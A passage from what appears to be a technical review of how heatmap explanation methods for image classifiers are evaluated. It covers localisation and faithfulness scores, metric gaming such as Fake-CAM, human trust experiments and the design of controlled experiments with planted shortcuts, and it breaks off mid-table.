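| Condition | Network | Classification ROC area | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
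| | Aligned with masks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Misaligned | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Aligned with masks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Misaligned | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Two networks that detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum equally well can have hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00 with the same explanation method. This gap is far larger than any between standard and robust networks in the ImageNet comparison, but Baniecki and colleagues produced it deliberately.

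Baniecki and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their main experiment, which combined three larger architectures with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP. The share of importance inside the mask usually differed by less than 0.1 between the aligned and misaligned versions, and at most by 0.174. The two versions also did not always predict equally well. With Integrated Gradients on a DenseNet-201, the ROC area was 0.759 for the aligned version and 0.605 for the misaligned one. The clearest comparison is a Swin transformer with SmoothGrad, because the ROC areas were nearly equal (0.724 and 0.723) while the share of top-ranked pixels inside the mask differed by 0.243. The earlier effect may have been larger because Grad-CAM is easier to steer than the other methods, or because the hit rate depends on a single pixel and so exaggerates the change. Baniecki and colleagues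 trained each model with only one random seed, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

It is also unclear what the fine-tuning changed, because the extra term penalises the heatmap rather than the use of the wrong evidence. A network can reduce this penalty by relying more on the diseased tissue, in which case the hit rate measures the model, as Baniecki and colleagues say. It can also rearrange its features so that Grad-CAM marks the tissue while the decision still depends on something else. The hit rate then measures neither the model's evidence nor the method's general quality, because the network has learned to produce the desired heatmaps. Covering the marked tissue in both versions of the network and comparing the drop in confidence would help to distinguish the two cases, but Baniecki and colleagues did not do this.

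We cannot tell from a low localisation score whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Baniecki and colleagues describe two studies of medical images that drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps localised conditions in chest X-rays poorly and concluded that doctors cannot rely on the explanation methods. Watson and colleagues found that heatmaps were inconsistent between networks and blamed the networks.

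Comparing several explanation methods can sometimes help show whether models score differently because they rely on different parts of the image or because a method displays what they rely on more clearly for some models. Robust models had clearly better box overlap than standard ones with the plain gradient, but almost the same overlap with Grad-CAM. If adversarial training had made the networks rely much more on the object, we would expect some improvement with Grad-CAM too. This suggests that the improvement lies mostly in how well the gradient shows what the networks rely on, as the robustness hypothesis requires. This is only weak evidence, because Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps could miss a shift from the edge of the object to its centre.

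### Scoring the model and the method together

One reply is that the effects of the model and the explanation method do not need to be separated. A doctor sees only the heatmap that a particular method produced for a particular network, and if it reliably marks the diseased tissue, she has little reason to care whether that is due to the method or the network. Baniecki and colleagues similarly propose evaluating the "model–explanation pipeline" as a whole and reporting how far fine-tuning can move its heatmaps towards or away from the masks.

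A hospital choosing between two finished products should test each network with the heatmaps that come with it. It should not reject the better combination just because its advantage comes from the network.

But the reply does not support the accuracy and robustness hypotheses. Under these hypotheses, changing the classifier makes its explanations better, but the pair's score can rise while the explanations stay exactly as faithful as before. The distinction also matters when a pair performs badly, because the remedy depends on which part is at fault. If the network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, the hospital needs a new network, and a new explanation method would at best hide the fault. Retraining the network would waste money if it already uses the right tissue and the heatmap is wrong.

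Agreement with masks is also not enough to show that a pair is good, since the aligned DenseNet's heatmaps would reassure a doctor even if the network did not use the tissue they mark. The pair should therefore also pass a faithfulness test, but differences in confidence and in the response to missing pixels can again affect the comparison between pairs.

### Heatmaps that win a score without being useful

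If a worthless heatmap can get an excellent score, a network may also get one for the wrong reasons. In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) claim to have produced such heatmaps with very good insertion and deletion scores. Their method, SHAPE, hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average loss of confidence when it is hidden. They describe the resulting heatmaps as "almost entirely incomprehensible by humans". Yet on a ResNet-101, SHAPE scored 0.844 on insertion and 0.088 on deletion, against 0.687 and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. It also beat Grad-CAM on both scores on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, where it was about level with RISE.

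The similarity to RISE is not a coincidence. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the average confidence when pixel $\lambda$ is visible, which is its importance in RISE, and let $H(\lambda)$ be the average when it is hidden. If every pixel is visible with probability $p$, the average over all masks is $F = pR(\lambda) + (1-p)H(\lambda)$. The SHAPE importance is the confidence $f(I)$ in the intact image minus $H(\lambda)$, so

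$$f(I) - H(\lambda) = f(I) - \frac{F}{1-p} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,R(\lambda).$$

Only the last term depends on the pixel, so with enough masks of the same kind, SHAP and RISE rank all pixels in the same order. Deletion and insertion use only this order. Differences can still come from the mask settings and from chance. Chowdhury and colleagues left each cell of a 7-by-7 grid visible with a probability of only 0.1, so usually about five cells were visible at a time. This probably explains the blotchy heatmaps.

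SHAPE is therefore a legitimate perturbation-based method with unusual settings, and it may deserve its good scores even if people cannot understand its heatmaps. The experiment does show that insertion and deletion do not measure whether people can understand an explanation, but these metrics were not designed for that purpose.

Fake-CAM is a much better example of gaming. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a heatmap that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. It is the same for every image and every network, so it contains no information about either. They built it to game Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures the loss of confidence as a percentage of the initial confidence. In the Grad-CAM++ paper's example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a 50% drop. A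 low value is supposed to show that the heatmap kept the relevant regions.

Fake-CAM keeps almost the entire image. Its Average Drop on VGG-16 was 0.15%, far better than the 66.42% for Grad-CAM and the 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods. Average Drop already divides by the initial confidence, so this correction does not stop an empty explanation from scoring well. Fake-CAM did worse than the real methods on Deletion, scoring 32.87% on VGG-16 compared with 8.82% to 11.59%. But on Insertion it scored 35.70% on the same network, better than Grad-CAM's 19.56%, even though almost all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and their order is arbitrary.

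A network with broader heatmaps can get a better (lower) Average Drop because more of the picture stays visible, which is also why Fake-CAM scores well. With Grad-CAM, the Average Drop was 66.42% for VGG-16 and 32.99% for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50's heatmaps also had a higher average brightness (22% of the maximum, against 16%), so some of its advantage may come from hiding less of the picture. Poppi and colleagues respond by combining Average Drop with a penalty for bright heatmaps and a measure of whether the heatmap stays the same when the method is applied to its own output. Fake-CAM's combined score is close to zero, though the penalty has the same weakness as other scores that reward sparse heatmaps.

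## Whether explanations that score better serve people better

Fake-CAM shows that a worthless heatmap can get a good score. Even a heatmap whose good score is justified may not help the person looking at it. Only experiments with human participants can test whether it does, and their results are easy to misread because researchers use the word "trust" for three different outcomes.

### Three outcomes called trust

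One outcome is approval, which means that a person finds the explanation clear or convincing, and a questionnaire can measure it. Another is reliance, which means that she follows the model's predictions, and it can be measured by her agreement with the model. The third is correct reliance, which means that she follows the predictions when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong. To measure this, the experimenter also has to compare people's behaviour on right and wrong predictions.

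Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right. Anna accepts every label, so 80 of her decisions are correct. Ben accepts 72 of the 80 right labels and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so 88 of his decisions are correct, even though he relies on the model less than Anna does.

In general, let $q$ be the share of predictions that are right, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be the shares of right and wrong predictions that a person accepts. Then

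$$\text{reliance} = q\,a_R + (1-q)\,a_W, \qquad \text{correct decisions} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W).$$

An explanation might make people more likely to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong, raising $a_R$ and $a_W$ by the same amount $d$. The share of correct decisions then changes by $(2q-1)d$. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this is a gain of $0.8d$, even though people are no better at spotting errors. If half of the predictions shown are wrong, the gain is zero. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions is therefore a better test of whether explanations help people tell them apart.

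Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it, and either kind of trust can be misplaced.

### Ratings of heatmaps from standard and robust models

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* is the only study here that asked people about heatmaps from standard and adversarially trained models. The 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each saw plain-gradient heatmaps for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, in three versions per image, without knowing which model each heatmap came from. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

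| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students clearly preferred the robust models' heatmaps. Many called the standard model's heatmaps too noisy, and students often described the robust model's unsmoothed heatmaps as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing improved the rating for sufficient information, but it changed trust by only 0.06 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.

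However, the model with the lowest trust rating had the highest clean accuracy on both data sets, by about 10 points. Someone who used these ratings to choose a classifier for ordinary photographs would get about twice as many errors. The robust models would deserve more trust if someone might tamper with the images, but the students couldn't tell from a heatmap whether to expect tampering.

The ratings also do not seem to reflect faithfulness. Trust rose by one point from the standard to the robust model, while AOPC for the same kind of heatmap changed by at most 0.03 on either data set. The students could see how sparse and tidy a heatmap was, but could not check whether it was faithful to the model.

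The study therefore measured approval. The trust statement refers to the model's classification, but the paper does not compare ratings for right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether the robust models' heatmaps would help anyone notice a mistake. The earlier crowdworker experiment with VGG-16 and AlexNet has a similar limit because it used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

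### Good, misleading and random heatmaps for the same predictions

In a randomised experiment with 1,058 people, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, varied the quality of the heatmap while keeping the predictions the same. Participants looked at photographs of faces and guessed each person's age. Depending on their group, they saw only the photograph, the photograph with the model's prediction, or both of these with one of three heatmaps:

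- The "strong" heatmap came from the model that made the prediction, computed with Integrated Gradients. It mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face.
- The "spurious" heatmap came from another model, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. It often marked the background as well as the face.
- The "random" heatmap was a cluster of blobs near the edge of the picture, which had nothing to do with the photograph.

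Chu and colleagues defined trust as agreement, measured by the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction. In the table, a positive change in this distance means less trust than in the group that saw only the prediction. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Mean error (years) | Change in distance from the model (years) | Rating of the explanation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
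| Photograph only | 10.0 | – | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 0 | – |
| Prediction, strong heatmap | 8.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Prediction, spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Prediction, random heatmap | 8.7 | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

Seeing the prediction made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap made no significant difference. The experimenters introduced the model to another group as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. That group's mean error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the prediction with the strong heatmap. People who saw the strong heatmap without the prediction did little better than those who saw only the photograph, with mean errors of 9.7 and 10.0 years.

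The paper reports that faulty explanations "did not significantly decrease trust", which is weaker than saying that they had no effect. Both estimates for faulty heatmaps point towards less trust, and the intervals include a drop of more than a year, compared with a baseline distance of 3.7 years. The experiment had enough participants to detect differences of about one year in people's errors, so it could easily have missed an effect of half a year. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the quality of the explanations was unimportant.

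It is also not clear that people should have trusted the model less. The faulty heatmaps accompanied the predictions of the strong model, which were as good as before, and the experimenters told participants how accurate the model was. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was a reasonable decision, and someone who rejected the predictions because of the heatmaps would probably have guessed worse. (Hiding the model's accuracy from other groups did not make the faulty heatmaps significantly more off-putting.)

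More worryingly, participants gave the random heatmaps an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 for how reasonable and easy to understand they were. If people rate blobs in the background this highly, a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

The strong heatmaps also did not seem to help people resist bad predictions. When the person's guess was fairly accurate but the model's was not, seeing the prediction increased the error by 1.1 years, with or without the strong heatmap. But Chu and colleagues appear to have sorted the cases partly by how accurate people's guesses were, which the treatment could influence, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall results.

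### Mathematical scores and people's performance

The next question is whether the scores from earlier sections predict which heatmaps will be useful. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on the same ResNet-50. Its analysis covers 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from only one method.

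For each of twelve ImageNet categories, the participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the category's images the network classifies correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations.

The values for people in the table combine the averages for Grad-CAM with the published differences for the other two methods.

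| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
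| Share of importance inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People's ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. They estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores, including deletion and localisation. Guided backpropagation is also the method whose heatmaps for ImageNet photographs hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights.

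The advantage of Grad-CAM is small, and the display may explain some of it. Participants saw the Grad-CAM heatmap on top of a clearly visible photograph, whereas the photograph was faint behind the LIME heatmap and absent behind the guided backpropagation heatmap. Every group also saw the original photograph above the heatmap. All three groups did poorly at the task. An error rate of 37% is high for people with a technical background, since random guessing would give 50%. There was no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps helped.

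Kares and colleagues also tested whether people did better on the categories whose heatmaps had better scores. For two of the three methods, people made smaller errors when deletion scores were better. A deletion score that was worse by 0.1 corresponded to an error about 4.3 percentage points larger with guided backpropagation and 2.4 points larger with LIME. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, errors were also smaller when localisation was better. But errors were larger with LIME when insertion scores were better, and with both Grad-CAM and LIME when heatmaps were more stable.

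The p-values make the evidence for these associations look stronger than it is. Everyone judged the same twelve categories, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between categories. So a comparison of heatmap scores across categories effectively has only twelve data points, however many people take part. A category that the network classifies easily may also have unusual heatmap scores and an accuracy that people can easily guess, without one causing the other.

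One of the scores may also have the wrong sign. The paper treats a low sparseness value as good, which makes Grad-CAM's broad blobs the most concise heatmaps and guided backpropagation's heatmaps the least concise. Entropy, its other measure of complexity, ranks the three methods in the opposite order. Most likely, a high sparseness value means a sparse heatmap, as with the Gini index. If so, two of the associations that the paper calls unexpected would be expected. Guided backpropagation would also lead on five scores instead of four, so the overall scores would disagree more with people's performance.

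Further evidence suggests that the scores are poor guides to usefulness. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmap methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios, and the benefit of each method varied widely between scenarios. According to Kares and colleagues, this study found no association between faithfulness scores and how well people could anticipate a classifier's predictions. Grad-CAM helped people with only one of the three classifiers.

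Faithfulness scores can still be valid, because a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help someone guess the next prediction. For example, it can show where the evidence is without showing what the network detected there. But a small gain in deletion or AOPC, such as some robust models have, is no reason to expect people to understand the model better.

### More confidence in wrong predictions

An explanation can do harm if it makes a mistake more convincing. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, studied this with six radiologists and 36 lung nodules, small growths that can be benign or malignant. The model explained its judgement by scoring visible attributes, such as how round a nodule was or how sharp its margin was, rather than by producing heatmaps. It could also show a typical example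 for each attribute.

The radiologists saw the predicted malignancy alone for twelve nodules, with attribute scores for another twelve, and with both scores and examples for the last twelve. Half of the predictions were wrong. When the model was right, the radiologists' diagnoses were more accurate with more explanation. When it was wrong, adding the scores alone made little difference, but adding both scores and examples made the diagnoses less accurate. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with the amount of explanation, while their confidence in right ones stayed about the same.

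This is the opposite of correct reliance, even though five of the six radiologists said that the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy.

However, this evidence is limited. Each level of explanation was tested on only six wrong predictions, or 36 judgements, and the nodules were different at each level, so some of the differences may be due to harder cases. The radiologists also had to work from single two-dimensional images without the patient's history, which could have made them more willing to defer to the model. In normal use the model is right about 93% of the time, so explanations that make doctors more likely to agree with it might still improve diagnoses on average. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful the additional missed cancers would be.

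### Explanations that helped people reject errors

The best-known evidence that explanations can reduce misplaced trust is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 people who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted the model. After they also saw LIME explanations, which marked the snow, only 3 did.

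This result is compatible with that of Chu and colleagues. The husky explanations were faithful and revealed a real fault in the model, while the faulty age heatmaps suggested a fault that the model making the predictions did not have. Participants in the husky experiment also decided whether to trust a model in general, while those in the age experiment guessed a person's age from a single photograph.

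But a fall in trust doesn't show that people relied on classifiers correctly, because the husky experiment included no good classifier that they should have continued to trust. The same people also gave both answers, so some may have changed their minds just from looking at the predictions again. A separate experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is more informative because people had to choose between two text classifiers. Chu and colleagues report that people with explanations picked the better one 90% of the time.

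Snow is an easy fault to see and understand. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that heatmaps are sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel also worked on the study with 1,150 participants, so this is not independent confirmation. He considers two possible remedies, changing the model to reason more like a person and using concept-based explanations. In support of the first, he reports that training networks to imitate human explanations also made them more accurate, and that robust networks tend to have explanations closer to human reasoning. These results are encouraging for plausibility, but a more human-looking heatmap could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive.

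*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) offers the most direct evidence that an explanation can help people judge when to rely on a classifier. Its classifiers compare a new photograph with training photographs, patch by patch, and choose the category most common among the closest matches. The explanation shows up to five of the matching photographs and marks the corresponding patches. If the classifier labels an ibex "parachute" and the matches are pictures of parachutes in a similar cloudy sky, a person can see that the label is wrong and why.

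Just over 700 people took part, about half judging labels on ImageNet photographs and half on photographs of birds. With each photograph, they saw the predicted label, the model's confidence and, in most groups, an explanation, and they decided whether the label was right. For each classifier, the researchers randomly drew 300 correctly and 300 incorrectly labelled photographs, so people could not do well just by agreeing more often. People rejected wrong labels more accurately with the correspondence-based explanations than with any other method in the study. When the model decided the photographs for which its confidence was high and people decided the rest, the two together were more accurate than either alone.

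None of the other methods was a heatmap, so the experiment does not show that heatmaps would have done worse. Some of the groups also worked with different classifiers, so they had different mistakes to catch. Still, the result does not fit well with a simple version of the accuracy hypothesis. The explanations from the two correspondence-based classifiers helped people catch mistakes, although these classifiers were slightly less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (74.9% and 74.4%) than a standard ResNet-50 (76.1%). They were 4 to 5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on photographs containing an adversarial patch, which fits the robustness hypothesis better. But both the helpful explanations and the robustness to patches come from the way these classifiers compare images, not from adversarial training.

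## How to design a test that separates the model from the method

The correspondence-based classifiers differed from the ResNet-50 in accuracy, robustness and type of explanation, so we cannot tell which difference made them succeed with human participants. Most comparisons of heatmaps have a milder form of the same problem. A sound experiment would vary accuracy, robustness and type of explanation one at a time, train several networks of each kind, and include images for which the experimenter knows the correct explanation.

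### Every method on every network

In a crossed design, the experimenter computes a heatmap for every combination of network, explanation method and image. We can then write the score of method $k$ on network $r$ and image $i$ as

$$y_{rki} = \mu + a_r + b_k + (ab)_{rk} + g_i + \varepsilon_{rki},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_r$ the effect of the network, $b_k$ the effect of the method, $(ab)_{rk}$ their interaction, $g_i$ the effect of the image and $\varepsilon_{rki}$ the remaining error. The accuracy and robustness hypotheses are about $a_r$, and the method hypothesis is about $b_k$.

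In the ImageNet comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training clearly raised box overlap for the plain gradient but hardly changed it for Grad-CAM, so the average gain describes neither method. An experiment with only one of these methods would have missed this interaction and found either a large benefit from robustness or almost none.

Some photographs are easier to explain than others, for instance because the object is large. If every network and method gets the same photographs, these differences cancel out of the comparison, unless one method does better on large objects and another on small ones. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) checks for this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters. It treats each photograph as a rater that ranks the methods, and calculates $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$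 is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If alpha is close to 0, the average ranking is a poor predictor of how the methods will rank on another photograph.

### Changing accuracy and robustness one at a time

Two fully trained networks, one standard and one robust, will almost never have the same clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* matched 184 robust models to standard ones with the same or a closely related architecture, and the robust model was more accurate in only two cases, by about 0.4 points each time. The experimenter therefore has to create the match, which takes three kinds of network:

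- a fully trained standard network,
- an adversarially trained network,
- a weaker standard network with the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one.

The robust network and the weaker standard one differ in robustness but not accuracy, so comparing them tests the effect of robustness. Comparing the two standard networks tests the effect of accuracy, since both have adversarial accuracy close to zero.

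The easiest way to get the weaker network is to save a checkpoint during standard training when its accuracy matches the robust network's. A standard ResNet-50 on its way to 76% accuracy on ImageNet passes through 56%, the robust version's final accuracy. But the checkpoint has also had less training, and heatmaps may change with training time for reasons other than accuracy. A second set of weaker networks, trained to the end on fewer images, would help to rule this out. The experimenter should also choose the checkpoint using different photographs from those in the final comparison, because a checkpoint that matches partly by luck will match less well on new images.

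Karimi and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale. They sorted their small networks into eight groups by accuracy and compared hyperparameter settings only within each group, because accuracy would otherwise have varied with the settings.

Robustness can also have more than two levels. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, used a procedure called TRADES, which trains a network $f$ to minimise

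$$L = L_{\text{classification}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

The second term penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its adversarially altered copy. (This $\alpha$ is a weight, not Krippendorff's $\alpha$.) Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increased a network's adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 34.9%. About two thirds of the increase had occurred by 0.5, so evenly spaced levels of robustness would require several weights below 0.5. Each level would also need its own standard network of equal clean accuracy.

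### Fixing the scores in advance

The results of Chen and colleagues also show how much can depend on the choice of score. To attack the heatmaps, Chen and colleagues altered an image until its heatmap resembled that of a different image, then measured the remaining distance between the two heatmaps. The table gives this distance for the least and most robust networks, in units of $10^{-7}$. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

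| TRADES weight | Distance before the attack | Distance after the attack | Reduction | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 10 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 38% |

The robust network's heatmaps are harder to manipulate when measured by the distance after the attack, easier when measured by the size of the reduction, and hardly different when measured by the proportional reduction. Someone who chose the score after seeing the results could report any of these conclusions.

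Testing nine explanation methods with four scores each gives 36 comparisons. If these were independent and no real effects existed, there would be an 84% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore write down one main score beforehand, along with the expected direction of each effect and the correction for differences in confidence.

The plan should also state the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points. A non-significant result may come from testing too few networks, but a confidence interval entirely within 2 points of zero is evidence against a hypothesis.

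### Why networks count and images do not

A claim about robust models also covers networks that nobody has trained yet, so the experimenter has to train several networks to measure how much they vary. The network effect $a_r$ combines the effect of the type of training with a chance deviation for the individual run. Using more images does not reduce this chance deviation.

Suppose an experimenter trains three standard and three robust networks and scores 2,000 images on each. The average scores of networks of the same type have a standard deviation of 3 points, and scores for single images have a standard deviation of 20 points around their network's average. The robust group happens to average 2.5 points higher. A test that treats all 6,000 scores per group as independent has a standard error of 0.37 points and a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. A test on the six network averages has a standard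 error of 2.5 points and a p-value of 0.37. Using infinitely many images would barely reduce the second test's standard error, whereas doubling the number of networks would reduce it to 1.75 points.

The number of networks needed depends on the size of the effect. To have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $\rho$) at the two-sided 5% level, an experiment needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2 + 3$$

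independent networks. This gives 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. With seven networks, as in the study of birds and Kahikatea trees, the true correlation would have to be about 0.89. The 90 checkpoints of Göller and colleagues came from nine training runs, which is enough for a correlation of about 0.82. For a comparison of standard and robust networks, 17 per group can detect a difference of one standard deviation between runs, and 64 per group can detect half of that.

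What differs between the runs also matters. The ten versions of each network that Re Depaolini and Hasson trained shared their pretrained weights, so they are closer to one network than to ten independent ones. The 30,000 networks of Karimi and colleagues all share one architecture and one random seed. A claim about convolutional networks in general needs several architectures, because thirty runs of a ResNet-50 can only support a claim about ResNet-50s.

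With 30 networks of each of the three kinds and 500 images, each explanation method must produce 45,000 heatmaps. At the speeds Nourelahi and colleagues measured, this would take about 26 minutes with Grad-CAM and 106 hours with RISE. Training 90 networks on ImageNet would take far more computing time, so a smaller data set seems the better choice for the main experiment.

Large numbers of images still help answer the narrower question of whether particular networks differ. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole data set and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three networks at a time. This is better than judging heatmaps one by one, but each result applies only to the three networks compared.

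### Planting evidence in the data

None of these precautions help if the score is wrong. Localisation scores are wrong when a network relies on something outside the marked object. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) tests heatmaps with planted evidence, which avoids this problem because the experimenter decides what the network should use.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out a procedure for planting evidence in text, which carries over to images fairly directly:

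1. Choose a shortcut, such as a small square whose colour determines the label.
2. Add it to some of the training images and relabel them according to the colour. Also make a test set in which every image has a square.
3. Train one network on the original images and another of the same architecture on the mixed set. The two should be about equally accurate on the original test images.
4. Verify that the second network uses the square, by measuring its accuracy on the test set with squares.
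5. Compute heatmaps with every explanation method.
6. Measure how many of the top-ranked pixels lie on the square.

The fourth step is essential for comparing networks, because without it a low score could mean that a network did not use the square. A stricter check is to change only the square's colour in each test image and see whether the prediction changes to match. A faint square is a problem for robust networks, because if the adversary can erase it within its budget, adversarial training will train the network not to rely on it.

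Several image benchmarks vary the strength of the shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras and varied the share of training images with a watermark. At 25%, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average in importance among twelve image segments, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At the strongest setting, its average rank was 1.5, and the network called every image with a watermark a zebra and every other image a horse. The heatmaps therefore revealed the shortcut well before accuracy did. But the correct explanation is fully known only at the strongest setting, because at 25% the network probably used both the watermark and the animal, in unknown proportions.

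*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses the same idea to test concept-based explanations on photographs of faces and everyday scenes. As the shortcut becomes more common in training, a network relies less on real content and its accuracy on clean images falls, so a good method should assign less importance to real concepts. One method assigned more importance to them on the faces, with a correlation of −0.84 between importance and clean accuracy, because the method's weights became arbitrarily large once clean accuracy had collapsed. The experiment used four shortcut rates, and with only four data points this correlation would have a p-value of 0.16. The published value of less than 0.01 must therefore be based on several results per rate, which is legitimate if they come from separately trained networks.

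Planting can also use natural photographs. Fresz and colleagues join four ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class under study and two from other classes. Their main score is the share of positive importance that falls on the two photographs from the class under study. This assumes that evidence for a class appears only in photographs with that label. One of their mosaics combines two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. A weak network may treat parts of the second breed's pictures as evidence for the first, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower. Mosaics are therefore suitable for comparing methods on one network, but they would favour the more accurate network in a test of the accuracy hypothesis. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter version by Rao and colleagues, in which each photograph has its own classifier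 output that the other three cannot influence.

### Planting evidence in the model

Even with planted data, training may produce a network that does something unexpected. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network takes a short list of numbers and performs one simple operation, so the correct importances follow from its construction. The table gives the average error of five explanation methods over five trials. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate the importances that SHAP uses. Each row has its own scale.

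| What the network does | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lets one feature cancel another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Lets one feature change another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| Treats a value of zero as meaningful | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
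| Computes a logical AND | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |

Every method correctly explains the weighted sum, but none is best on all five tests. Some failures have obvious causes. Gradient × input assigns no importance to a feature whose value is zero, even when the zero matters. Cancellation reduces the hidden units' gradients to zero, so the gradient-based methods miss both features involved.

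Other errors may come from different definitions of importance. Lee and colleagues define a feature's correct importance by setting the feature to a reference value, usually zero. Shapley methods instead divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved, which may explain part of their error in the third row.

The tests also exposed a software fault that nobody would have noticed on an ordinary photograph. In a network where some features could not affect the prediction, the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 with the default settings of Captum, a widely used library. The error was zero with the calculation that the original DeepLIFT paper recommends.

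For images, Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with five random seeds each, instead of building networks. The images showed shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced data, every object appeared equally often on every background, while in the imbalanced data, some backgrounds went with particular objects.

| Network and data | Test accuracy | DeepLIFT, share on the object | Gradient × image, share on the object | Integrated Gradients, share on the object |
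|---|---|---|---|---|
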